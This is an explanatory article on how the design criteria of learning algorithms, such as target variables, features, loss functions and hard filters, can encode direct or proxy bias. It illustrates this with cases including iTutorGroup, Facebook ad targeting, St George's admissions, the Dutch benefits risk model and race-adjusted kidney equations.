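# Direct and Proxy Bias in the Design Criteria Given to Learning Algorithms

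## How can the instructions given to an algorithm be biased?

A learning algorithm is a computer program that works out a decision rule from past examples, rather than having a person write the rule. Banks use such programs to decide who gets credit, and employers use them to sift job applications. Before any learning starts, people choose what the program should predict, which facts about a person it may use, and whom it should turn away regardless of the prediction. These choices are the algorithm's design criteria. They can put people at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, written S, which is a trait such as race, sex or religion that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions.

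Direct bias comes from a criterion that names S, such as a rule that refuses women. Proxy bias comes from a criterion that names something else, which stands in for S. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two ethnic groups, and that 400 of the first group but only 100 of the second live north of the river. A lender that refuses everyone north of the river turns away 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the word "ethnicity" appears nowhere in its rules. (Scholars dispute how closely a feature must track S, and what else must hold, before it counts as a proxy.)

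In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it disadvantages some people both systematically and unfairly. A gap in outcomes alone is therefore not enough. A credit program that refuses people who persistently fail to pay their bills is not biased, because the ground for refusal is reasonable, but a program that marks applicants down for ethnic surnames is biased. If a random glitch spoils the record of one applicant with such a surname, that is unfair to the applicant, but it is an error rather than a bias because it could have happened to anybody.

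### One lender's choices

When a lender wants software to approve or refuse personal loans, its engineers first choose the target variable (Y), the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Databases don't directly record who is a "good customer", so the engineers need a measurable substitute, such as default within two years or expected profit. Expected profit also rewards a borrower's willingness to accept a high interest rate, so the two targets can rank the same applicants quite differently. Adair Morse of Berkeley notes in slides on lending that courts accept creditworthiness as the target but not expected profit.

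Engineers often arrive at a model's target through a series of small substitutions. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One project was for "CarCorp" (a pseudonym), which sells car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. A manager asked for better leads. The staff first defined a good lead as one that a dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the staff moved on to credit scores, and finally to whether a person's score was above 500. They had score ranges for only about a tenth of the leads, the model did little better than chance near that cutoff, and the company halted the project. At each step the staff chose a target that the available data allowed. Across the fieldwork, Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely made such choices with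 explicit ethical considerations in mind.

S can enter openly at this stage if the engineers design the algorithm to predict it. The American store chain Target reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to build a pregnancy score for advertising. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, points out that an organisation could use the same kind of prediction to discriminate against pregnant women. S can also enter covertly if someone picks a prediction target because it tracks race or sex. Passi and Barocas call this a "purposeful proxy" and warn that it may be hard to prove, since the target looks neutral.

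Bias can also enter through the features, the facts about each applicant that the model receives. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta and colleagues, 2017) describes direct bias as the system's use of a feature for the protected class, which an auditor can confirm by reading the code or by experiment. Proxies, which stand in for the protected class, are harder to spot. In a case that ended in 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student lender Earnest had used a "Cohort Default Rate" in its model. *Disparate Impact Lives*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, explains that this was the average rate of loan default associated with a particular college, so an applicant's chances depended partly on how other people from the same college had repaid. The state alleged that the variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White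 ones. Earnest denied all the allegations and settled for $2.5 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *2025 Student Loan Lawsuits and Challenges*, so the case shows what a regulator objects to, but no court ruled on the allegations.

After choosing the target and features, the engineers choose a loss function, which assigns a number to each kind of error. Training looks for the rule with the lowest average loss. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant defaults, and let X be the applicant's features. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that the best possible rule compares a risk score, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), with a cut-off. The cut-off is 1/2 if both kinds of error cost the same, but for lenders they seldom do. Suppose a defaulted loan costs *d* and a wrongly refused customer costs *c*. The expected cost is r(x)·d for approving an applicant and (1 − r(x))·c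 for refusing one, so refusing is cheaper whenever r(x) is greater than c/(c + d). If a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk is above 10%.

Engineers could make either number depend on S. They could count a bad loan to a woman as two errors, or set a stricter cut-off for women than for men. Penalising part-time workers instead could have much the same effect in a country where most part-time workers are women. Even a loss function that treats every error alike can favour one group. Chouldechova and Roth (2020) give the example of a majority that hires tutors, sits a college entrance test several times and reports only the best score, and a minority that does none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups. If one formula cannot fit both, minimising average error fits the majority, because the majority supplies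 most of the errors.

Hard filters are fixed, unlearned rules that exclude people before or after the model scores them. Earnest's three-stage process used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants early (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). One rule was based on immigration status. The state's settlement requires Earnest to drop both that rule and the Cohort Default Rate, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Whether the immigration rule was direct or proxy bias depends on whether one treats immigration status as protected in itself or as a stand-in for national origin. An applicant whom a filter removes at the start never gets a score, so an audit of the model's scores alone would miss the exclusion.

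Some criteria are instructions written in ordinary language for staff or for an AI model that reads applications. "Be careful with applicants of this faith" is directly biased. "Prefer people with unbroken careers" can be biased by proxy, since it is likely to count against women who took time off to raise children. Other criteria may be unwritten. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the state alleged Earnest's underwriters often bypassed the models without clear standards, and favoured applicants on assumptions about future income drawn from their careers or education.

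### Bias without a motive

An algorithm can discriminate without being designed to. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that people often confuse. The "trainer" uses past data to produce the rule that does best on a stated objective, and the "screener" is that rule, which scores each new applicant. If S is among the inputs and helps to reduce the loss, the trainer will generally produce a screener that uses it. If the engineers remove S, the remaining inputs may still reveal it in combination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. In a country such as the United States, its model would sort people by ancestry without anyone having asked for that, and would do better than chance, because DNA carries information about ancestry and ancestry correlates with income.

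Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), grants that developers may intend to discriminate but holds that the algorithm itself cannot. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude from this lack of intent that an algorithm's bias can be easier to investigate than a person's. A manager who passes over a candidate may lie about the reason or not know it, whereas the objective, inputs and training sample used to build a screening algorithm can all be kept on file, and an investigator can rerun the algorithm with one fact changed. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the firm keeps the files and has to hand them over, and they call for rules that would require it.

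### Design or data?

Much of what people call algorithmic bias starts in the data. *Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) lists three sources: unrepresentative training data, biased past human decisions, and badly measured outcomes. A rough way to tell these from biased design criteria is to imagine that the lender had complete and accurate records on everyone. Those records would remove gaps in the sample, but a rule against lending north of the river would work exactly as before.

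Bias in the target variable is hard to attribute to the data or the instructions alone. Arrest records are a skewed record of crime, which is a flaw in the data, but someone had to decide that a model of "crime" would predict arrests. Passi and Barocas add that engineers usually test a model on data with the same kind of labels as the training data, so a model that perfectly reproduces skewed labels will score very well.

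A gap between groups may also have nothing to do with direct or proxy bias. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of pupils from poorly funded schools, whose college applications may be weaker on average no matter how carefully a college designs its screening. A disparity is therefore a reason to examine the design criteria, but it does not show that they are at fault.

### Two classifications

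Most writing on the subject builds on two older schemes. One is by Friedman and Nissenbaum, who examined 17 computer systems and sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from individuals who influence the design. Their examples include a client who writes personal racial prejudice into the specification for loan software, which is direct bias, and a loan program that marks down applicants from "undesirable" neighbourhoods, which is proxy bias. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from trying to turn a human quality into a number. Sabre and Apollo, two airline reservation systems of the 1980s, showed travel agents only two to five flights per screen. Agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so a small preference in the ranking rule was worth a great deal to the airline it favoured. Emergent bias appears after the design is finished,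 when the users or the setting change. A lender would risk it by building a model for salaried city workers and then opening branches among seasonal farm workers.

That scheme has no separate place for training data. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) instead follows the steps of building a model. It starts with the definition of the target variable. The second step is the training data, where past prejudice can distort the labels and poor sampling can leave people out. The third is feature selection. An employer that judges applicants by their university's reputation, because that information is free, will misjudge capable people from groups that seldom attend famous universities. The paper then turns to proxies, which are criteria that help predict the outcome but also happen to reveal S. For example, the staffing-software company Evolv found that distance from home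 to work was among the best predictors of who would quit, but left it out because housing in the United States is racially segregated.

Their last entry is masking, the deliberate use of a neutral-looking criterion to hide an intention to discriminate. Barocas had earlier discussed a commentator's example in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, where a firm guesses customers' race from the music they listen to, then denies them loans. Barocas and Selbst nonetheless told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2015, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, that unintentional discrimination was the more pressing worry. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an elaborate and expensive disguise. Cheaper software weakens the part of this argument about cost, but not the part about proof.

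In United States law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The European and British counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination, though the boundaries fall in somewhat different places. These legal categories do not correspond exactly to direct and proxy bias. For example, a lender that uses postcodes in order to keep out Black applicants is using a proxy, but Passi and Barocas class the purposeful choice of a proxy as a form of disparate treatment.

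## When have systems been told outright to sort people by race, sex or religion?

Someone can write an openly biased criterion into a system as a rule, or the builders can have the system imitate past decisions in which race or sex already counted. Investigators have documented both, and which one occurred affects what they can prove about the people responsible.

### A typed-in age limit

iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2023), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that the group had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. This was a hard filter on date of birth, with sex deciding which cut-off applied, so it would turn away a woman of 57 but not a man of the same age. The agency counted more than 200 qualified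 applicants whom the software had rejected.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the software rejected one applicant, a woman over 55, when she gave her real birth date. She exposed the age rule by applying again with a later birth date and getting an interview.

The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022 under the federal law against age discrimination, and the case ended in a court-approved settlement in September 2023. The company agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but if it starts again, an injunction bars it from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. The injunction runs for at least five years and was still in force in August 2025. The company denied wrongdoing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tutoring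 firm settles US agency's first bias lawsuit involving AI software*, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the facts.

Many reports called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination. The law firm Seyfarth disputes that label in its *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), because the complaint describes software that asked for a date of birth and applied a cut-off. The software did not learn this rule from data. That made no difference to the applicants, but it makes responsibility easier to assign, because a person had to choose the numbers 55 and 60.

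### Facebook's exclusion menus

In October 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, bought an advert in Facebook's housing categories. Their article *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* describes how they targeted people looking for a home and used a menu to exclude anyone with an "Ethnic Affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the advert 15 minutes later. The advertiser chose the criterion, but Facebook had built the menu and sorted its users into the groups. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, which opened an investigation the next month, found that the menu had no option for excluding white people.

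Facebook replied that an ethnic affinity was not the same as race. The company did not ask members their race, and it assigned affinities from the pages and posts they had liked. This is a fair description of the data, since a white user who followed many Black musicians might well have been placed in the African-American group. But the criterion was still direct, even though Facebook inferred who belonged in each group. The menu named ethnic groups and was listed under "Demographics", so an advertiser who ticked the box knew whom the advert was meant to exclude.

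In February 2017 Facebook promised to stop approving adverts for housing, jobs or credit that targeted racial categories. ProPublica tested the promise that November with dozens of rental adverts that excluded, among others, African Americans, Spanish speakers and mothers of high school children, and Facebook approved them all. It had renamed the ethnic category "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it from "Demographics" to "Behaviors", but the reporters could find no other change in the buying system. A Facebook vice president blamed a technical failure for the missing checks. Facebook also approved 20 fake adverts that Washington's investigators had meanwhile placed for flats, jobs, loans, insurance, restaurants and nightclubs, each excluding at least one ethnic minority.

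Sex was even easier to select. The US housing department (HUD, 2018) complained that Facebook let advertisers show housing adverts only to men or only to women. HUD's *Charge of Discrimination*, issued in March 2019, describes the control as a toggle button. Advertisers used it in the first of two phases, when they defined who was eligible to see an advert. Facebook's software then picked the actual viewers from that pool, so anyone excluded in the first phase could not be shown the advert.

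The same menus contained the clearest documented filter on religion. Some of ProPublica's rental adverts in 2017 excluded Jews and Christians, and another excluded people "interested in Islam, Sunni Islam and Shia Islam". Facebook took 22 minutes to approve that last advert and no more than three minutes to approve each of the others. HUD's 2018 complaint lists interest in the "Christian Church", "Sikhism", "Hinduism" and the "Bible" among the criteria advertisers could use to show or hide a housing advert, and its later charge adds that they could restrict the audience to people classified as "Christian". These options name religions, although an interest in Hinduism is not quite the same as being a Hindu. "Hijab Fashion", another interest that advertisers could exclude, is better described as a proxy.

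Facebook had about 221 million active users in the United States at the time of the charge, so the options could have affected many people, but the number who actually missed an advert is unknown. The reporters and the Washington investigators used fake adverts to test what Facebook would accept, and those tests do not show how often real landlords used the options.

Facebook temporarily removed the ethnic exclusions in late November 2017, but Washington State's investigators found that advertisers could still exclude people by religious affiliation or sexual orientation. In 2018 Facebook signed a binding agreement with the state to permanently remove options to exclude people by race, creed, national origin, sexual orientation or disability from adverts for housing, jobs, credit, insurance and businesses open to the public. It paid $90,000 in costs and said it would make the change nationwide.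 Sandberg (2019) announced in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising* that, under settlements with civil rights groups, Facebook would also stop letting housing, job and credit advertisers target by age, gender or zip code. HUD's charge led to a federal case that was settled in June 2022, and the settlement also dealt with a later audience tool.

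### Copying prejudiced selectors

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, helped to choose which applicants to interview, and wanted to save time and make the choices more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues made their decisions and wrote a program to mimic them. Nobody set out to write a rule against women or ethnic minorities. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human selectors, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the initial screening, which eliminated about three-quarters of applicants.

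The national application form had no question about race. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the program deduced race from an applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program classified people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman lowered it by three points on average.

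Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an open door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, enter an application. He asked Evans to mark the candidate as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. With the same candidate marked as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant no interview. IEEE Spectrum says the program deducted points, whereas in Collier's account the penalty raised the score. The two accounts agree on the amount, since the gap of 18 equals 15 plus 3.

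Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. They stress that the program was only reflecting a bias the selectors already had. St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The other schools may well have discriminated more, but they had no program that an outsider could test.

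Franglen wrote the biased rules by hand, but he set the size of each penalty by adjusting the program until its results matched the selectors' gradings. Machine learning automates that adjustment. Franglen's program discriminated because it was designed to agree with past selectors as often as possible, including when they were prejudiced.

The origin of the weights also gave the school an excuse. When an internal review found that the program used names and birthplaces, Franglen assured the committee that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would have little effect. Collier adds that Evans had raised concerns in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

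Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, then the British regulator. The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination and published its report in February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school had accepted the findings and revised its admissions procedures. The Commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school. The school tried to contact people the program might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission recommended that the national form ask about race, because without that information no school could compare how it treated different groups.

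### Nationality as a sign of risk

The Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority, chose nationality as an input to a model but let the model set the weights. From April 2013 to November 2019, this "risk classification model" picked out applications for housing and childcare benefit for staff to check by hand. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official review, explains that the model combined various indicators into a risk score each month, and that the highest-scoring applications went to staff. Employees made every decision about entitlement. For childcare benefit, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, according to *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, a summary by the Dutch data protection authority.

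Nationality had some relevance to childcare benefit, because a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. The data protection authority considered this in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, but concluded that the indicator was unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, because the office could have used less intrusive information. It also found the indicator discriminatory, because treating people differently by nationality was disproportionate to the aim.

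The investigation was slow partly because the tax authority's first answers were wrong. In July 2017 it told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this answer had been incomplete. The office permanently shut down the model in July 2020. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million, according to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

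The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. The 2024 review compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other kinds of check, and found no sign that staff had handled the model's selections more harshly. The benefits office's own staff went through the files, although two outside professors validated the work. One of the two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable. The review also did not determine whether the model had selected the right people. New applicants who were selected had to wait for their money until the check was over, even if they had done nothing wrong.

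The model was one part of a larger scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of childcare benefit fraud, and refused to explain what was wrong with their applications. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. Many victims must therefore have come to the authorities' attention in some other way. The tax authority also had spreadsheets that selected people by nationality and postcode. Ministerie van Financiën's *Risico Analyse Model (RAM) bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), a letter to parliament, discusses an inquiry into their effects.

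Britain's Home Office used nationality similarly. From 2015 its "streaming tool" graded visa applications green, amber or red, and people of certain nationalities were more likely to get a red grade, which brought closer scrutiny. The department refused to publish its list of nationalities, so outsiders could not work out how many people it affected. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it could reinforce itself because refusals made a nationality look riskier, which then led to more refusals. In August 2020, before any hearing, the Home Office withdrew the tool for a redesign. It did not accept the allegations, but said the interim system would not use nationality.

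### Ethnicity as the thing to detect

Some Chinese surveillance products make ethnicity the target variable. Their developers train a model on labelled photographs of faces to predict whether a new face belongs to a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim ethnic group from Xinjiang. A camera system can then record the prediction or alert the police. The *New York Times* reported in April 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run such software on residents about 500,000 times in one month. The number of people scanned may have been much smaller.

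Companies' own documents support the reporting. In 2019 IPVM, a video surveillance trade publication, found a marketing page by the camera maker Hikvision that advertised automatic identification of Uyghurs. Hikvision took the page down after IPVM asked about it. In 2020 IPVM found a 2018 Huawei test report in which Megvii's face recognition system passed a test of its "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and had not been used in the real world. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to Hikvision, Megvii and several other Chinese technology companies, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

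A classifier of this kind learns what a Uyghur face looks like from examples, as any other face recognition model learns from its data, but somebody had to choose the category, collect the photographs and label them. Although most Uyghurs are Muslim, the software predicts ethnicity from appearance and has no information about anyone's beliefs, so it does not filter on religion as Facebook's menu did.

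### Race in kidney tests

Doctors have offered the most serious defence of an explicit racial criterion. They judge how well a patient's kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. In 2009, Levey and colleagues published the CKD-EPI equation, which used creatinine, age, sex and race. Laboratories using it calculated an estimate from the first three and multiplied it by 1.159 if the patient was Black. An older equation had used a multiplier of about 1.2.

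The multiplier came from studies in which researchers had measured GFR directly and found that Black participants had, on average, a higher GFR than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Leaving race out would have made their kidneys look worse than they were. That can also do harm, since a patient with a falsely low estimate may get too small a dose of a drug or hear that they cannot donate a kidney to a relative. Defenders could therefore say that the equation named race to estimate Black patients' GFR accurately. Unlike with a hiring rule, researchers could also check the equation against a direct measurement of what it was supposed to predict.

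Critics replied that race is a poor biological measure. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), questioned the usual explanation that Black people have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. Laboratories also apply the same multiplier to everyone a clinic records as Black, whatever their build or ancestry. A higher estimate can delay treatment. In the United States, an adult can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once GFR falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). If *g* is 18, a patient who is not Black qualifies. For a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex, the laboratory would report 18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9, and the patient would not qualify until their kidneys got worse.

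In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Inker and colleagues (2021) had fitted the new equation from scratch and compared it with the old one in about 4,000 people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in the same units as above. A plus sign means the equation made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

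| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, fitted again without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the multiplier would have almost doubled the typical error for Black patients. For them, the new equation's error is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction, and the new equation is less accurate for everyone else. The gap between the two groups grew from 3.2 to 7.5. These figures support the claim that race added information that creatinine, age and sex did not supply. They do not show which error is worse, since an overestimate can delay a transplant and an underestimate can lead to a needless diagnosis or too little medicine.

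Inker and colleagues also tested an equation that combines creatinine with cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle. The equation didn't use race, but it was more accurate than an equation based on either substance alone, and the differences between the groups were smaller. The case for the race multiplier was therefore strongest when creatinine was the only measurement available.

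From January 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equations had held back and to correct their waiting times. The Associated Press reported in spring 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time. The multiplier had therefore made a large difference to their place in the queue, but the figures do not yet show how many lived longer because of the correction. The 2021 equation still includes sex, which has attracted far less controversy.

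## Why does removing race or sex from the inputs often fail?

The simplest way to stop a model from using race or sex is to delete that column from its inputs. Computer scientists call this blindness, or fairness through unawareness. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) defines it as the condition that two people whose other inputs are identical must get the same decision, whichever group each belongs to. A model that never receives race or sex satisfies this automatically. But the condition applies only to people whose other inputs are identical, and groups usually differ in where they live and what work they do. A lender can therefore meet the condition and still turn away most of one group.

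### Other features carry the deleted information

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes "redundant encoding", in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another that is nearly equivalent in practice. One of its examples is redlining, the refusal to do business in certain neighbourhoods. The paper also warns about advertising systems that use months or years of a person's online activity, because group membership may be encoded throughout the record. Such an encoding can have an effect even if nobody knows about it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses the term more broadly, for any way of predicting group membership from the other features.

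Suppose a town has 500 people in group A and 500 in group B. In group B, 90% live in the South of the town and 30% subscribe to a certain magazine. In group A, 10% live in the South and 1% subscribe to the magazine. Everyone who doesn't live in the South lives in the North.

| Trait | Members of A who have it | Members of B who have it | Chance that a person with the trait is in B |
|---|---|---|---|
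| Lives in South | 50 (10%) | 450 (90%) | 0.90 |
| Takes the magazine | 5 (1%) | 150 (30%) | 0.968 |
| Both | 0.5 on average (0.1%) | 135 (27%) | 0.996 |

The last row assumes that the two traits are independent within each group, so Southerners in B are no more likely than Northerners in B to subscribe to the magazine. Living in the South is nine times as common in B as in A, and subscribing is 30 times as common. Because the groups are the same size, the odds that a Southern subscriber belongs to B are 9 × 30 = 270 to 1, a probability of 0.996.

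The magazine is a precise but narrow proxy. A lender that refused all subscribers would almost never refuse a member of A, but would refuse only 30% of B. The postcode is less precise but much broader, since rejecting everyone in South would exclude 90% of B and 10% of A. An auditor who checked only how reliably each feature identifies a person's group would worry more about the magazine, although the postcode can do far more harm.

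Features that are each weakly correlated with race or sex can together predict it well. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such visit is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many similar clues. If 55% of women and 45% of men visited each of a set of websites, and visits were independent within each sex, a guess based on one site would be right 55% of the time. Counting visits across 100 sites would raise this to about 84%, and across 500 sites to about 99%. In practice, visits to different sites are correlated, so a real system would need more sites to do as well.

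Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude in that chapter that, with many features, a model trained without S will be essentially equivalent to one trained with it. That conclusion is too strong for a model with only a few inputs. In the invented town, for example, a rule based on postcode treats 50 people in each group differently from a rule based on the group itself. Deleting the proxies as well is seldom practical, according to the online textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, partly because engineers can't foresee every combination of features that a model could use to approximate S.

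### The remaining features gain weight

Redundant encoding allows a model to treat the groups differently even when race and sex are not inputs. Training pushes the model towards doing so because of omitted-variable bias, an old problem in statistics. When a variable that helps predict the outcome is missing, the variables correlated with it absorb part of its effect.

Suppose that in the same town, a person's recorded risk of default is 0.05 + 0.10S + 0.03P, where S = 1 for group B and P = 1 for the South. Living in the South adds three percentage points to a person's risk, and belonging to B adds ten. A model given both group and postcode will learn these weights, but one given only the postcode can do no better than assign everyone in an area that area's average risk.

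| Group and area | People | Recorded risk | Score without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, North | 450 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A, South | 50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B, North | 50 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| B, South | 450 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The postcode's weight has grown from 0.03 to 0.17 − 0.06 = 0.11. In general, the new weight is the postcode's own effect plus the effect of S multiplied by the difference between the two areas in the share of residents who belong to B. Here that is 0.03 + 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.11. Most of what looks like the effect of a postcode is now the effect of the deleted attribute. (Statisticians can undo this distortion if they have S while they train the model, even if the finished model never uses it.)

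Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose score is above 10%. With S among the inputs, it would refuse all 500 members of B and nobody in A. Without S, it refuses everyone in the South, including 450 members of B and 50 of A. Removing S therefore helps the 50 members of B who live in the North but changes nothing for the other 450. The 50 members of A in the South are now refused loans because their neighbours raise their score to 17%, although their own recorded risk is 8%.

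A model can also give weight to features that have nothing to do with default. If the engineers add the magazine to the blind model, a Northerner who takes it has a 0.77 chance of being in B, so the model estimates their risk at 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.77 ≈ 0.127. For a Northerner who does not take the magazine, the estimate is about 0.057. The lender would refuse the first and accept the second, although in this example the magazine makes no difference to anyone's risk.

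The figure of 0.10 may reflect how lenders treated members of B rather than how reliable they are as borrowers. Lenders may have charged them higher interest, which makes loans harder to repay, or been quicker to record their late payments as defaults. The blind model would then extend the effects of that treatment to everyone in the South.

Some engineers instead include S and check whether its weight is statistically significant. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), about a model that predicts whether reuniting children with their families will succeed, warns against both this check and simply deleting S. A significance test shows only whether S matters after the model has accounted for every other variable. If recorded risk in the town were 0.06 in the North and 0.17 in the South for both groups, S would have no weight, but the lender would still refuse 90% of B. Whether that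 was unfair would depend on why Southerners default more often, which the test can't show.

### Facebook's blind audience tool

The best measurement of how removing such inputs affects a large working system comes from Facebook. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and found other users with "common qualities". After the 2019 settlements with civil rights groups, Facebook built a version called Special Ad Audiences for housing, job and credit adverts. It ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code and the profile field "interested in", but could still use people's online behaviour.

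Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with a known share of men and women. From each list they had Facebook create one audience with each tool, then ran the same advert, for Google's search engine, to both. They could do this because Facebook did not check whether an advert they labelled as a job, housing or credit advert really was one.

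When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advert through the ordinary tool and 91.2% through the blind tool. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. Age gave similar results. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 with either tool, and lists of people aged 65 or over produced averages between 57 and 63. Removing the profile fields therefore had only a small effect.

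Race was harder to test because Facebook did not report the race of an advert's viewers. North Carolina records voters' race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues uploaded separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters from the state. They then measured how much Facebook's estimate of an audience's size fell when they excluded one of the lists. If a list could reach 81,000 people on its own and excluding it cut the estimate by 37,000, about 46% of those people were in the audience.

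| People on the original list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these figures, the blind tool is, if anything, more skewed than the ordinary one. A Black voter was about five times as likely as a white voter to be in the blind audience built from Black voters, and just under four times as likely to be in the ordinary audience. But Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 fresh samples of each race and found a slightly smaller skew with the blind tool. The racial results are weaker evidence than those for sex and age because most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists and their race was unknown.

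The experimenters also posed as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They generated every email address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", about 12.4 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they showed a job advert to the blind audience built from these employees, 88% of viewers were men, compared with 54% when the audience came from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of viewers in the first case and 15% in the second.

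Facebook's tool was designed to find people who resembled those on an advertiser's list. If everyone on the list is a woman, the tool can find similar people by using whatever distinguishes women from men online. The list was itself a design criterion, and deleting the gender field did not change it. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking its settlement.

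Some of the skew came from a later stage, when Facebook chose which members of an audience would see an advert. Within one roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people shown an advert for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those shown an advert for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. This stage can't explain why the employees' audience differed so much from the random one, since the same advert ran for both at the same time and on the same budget.

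### Amazon's recruitment model

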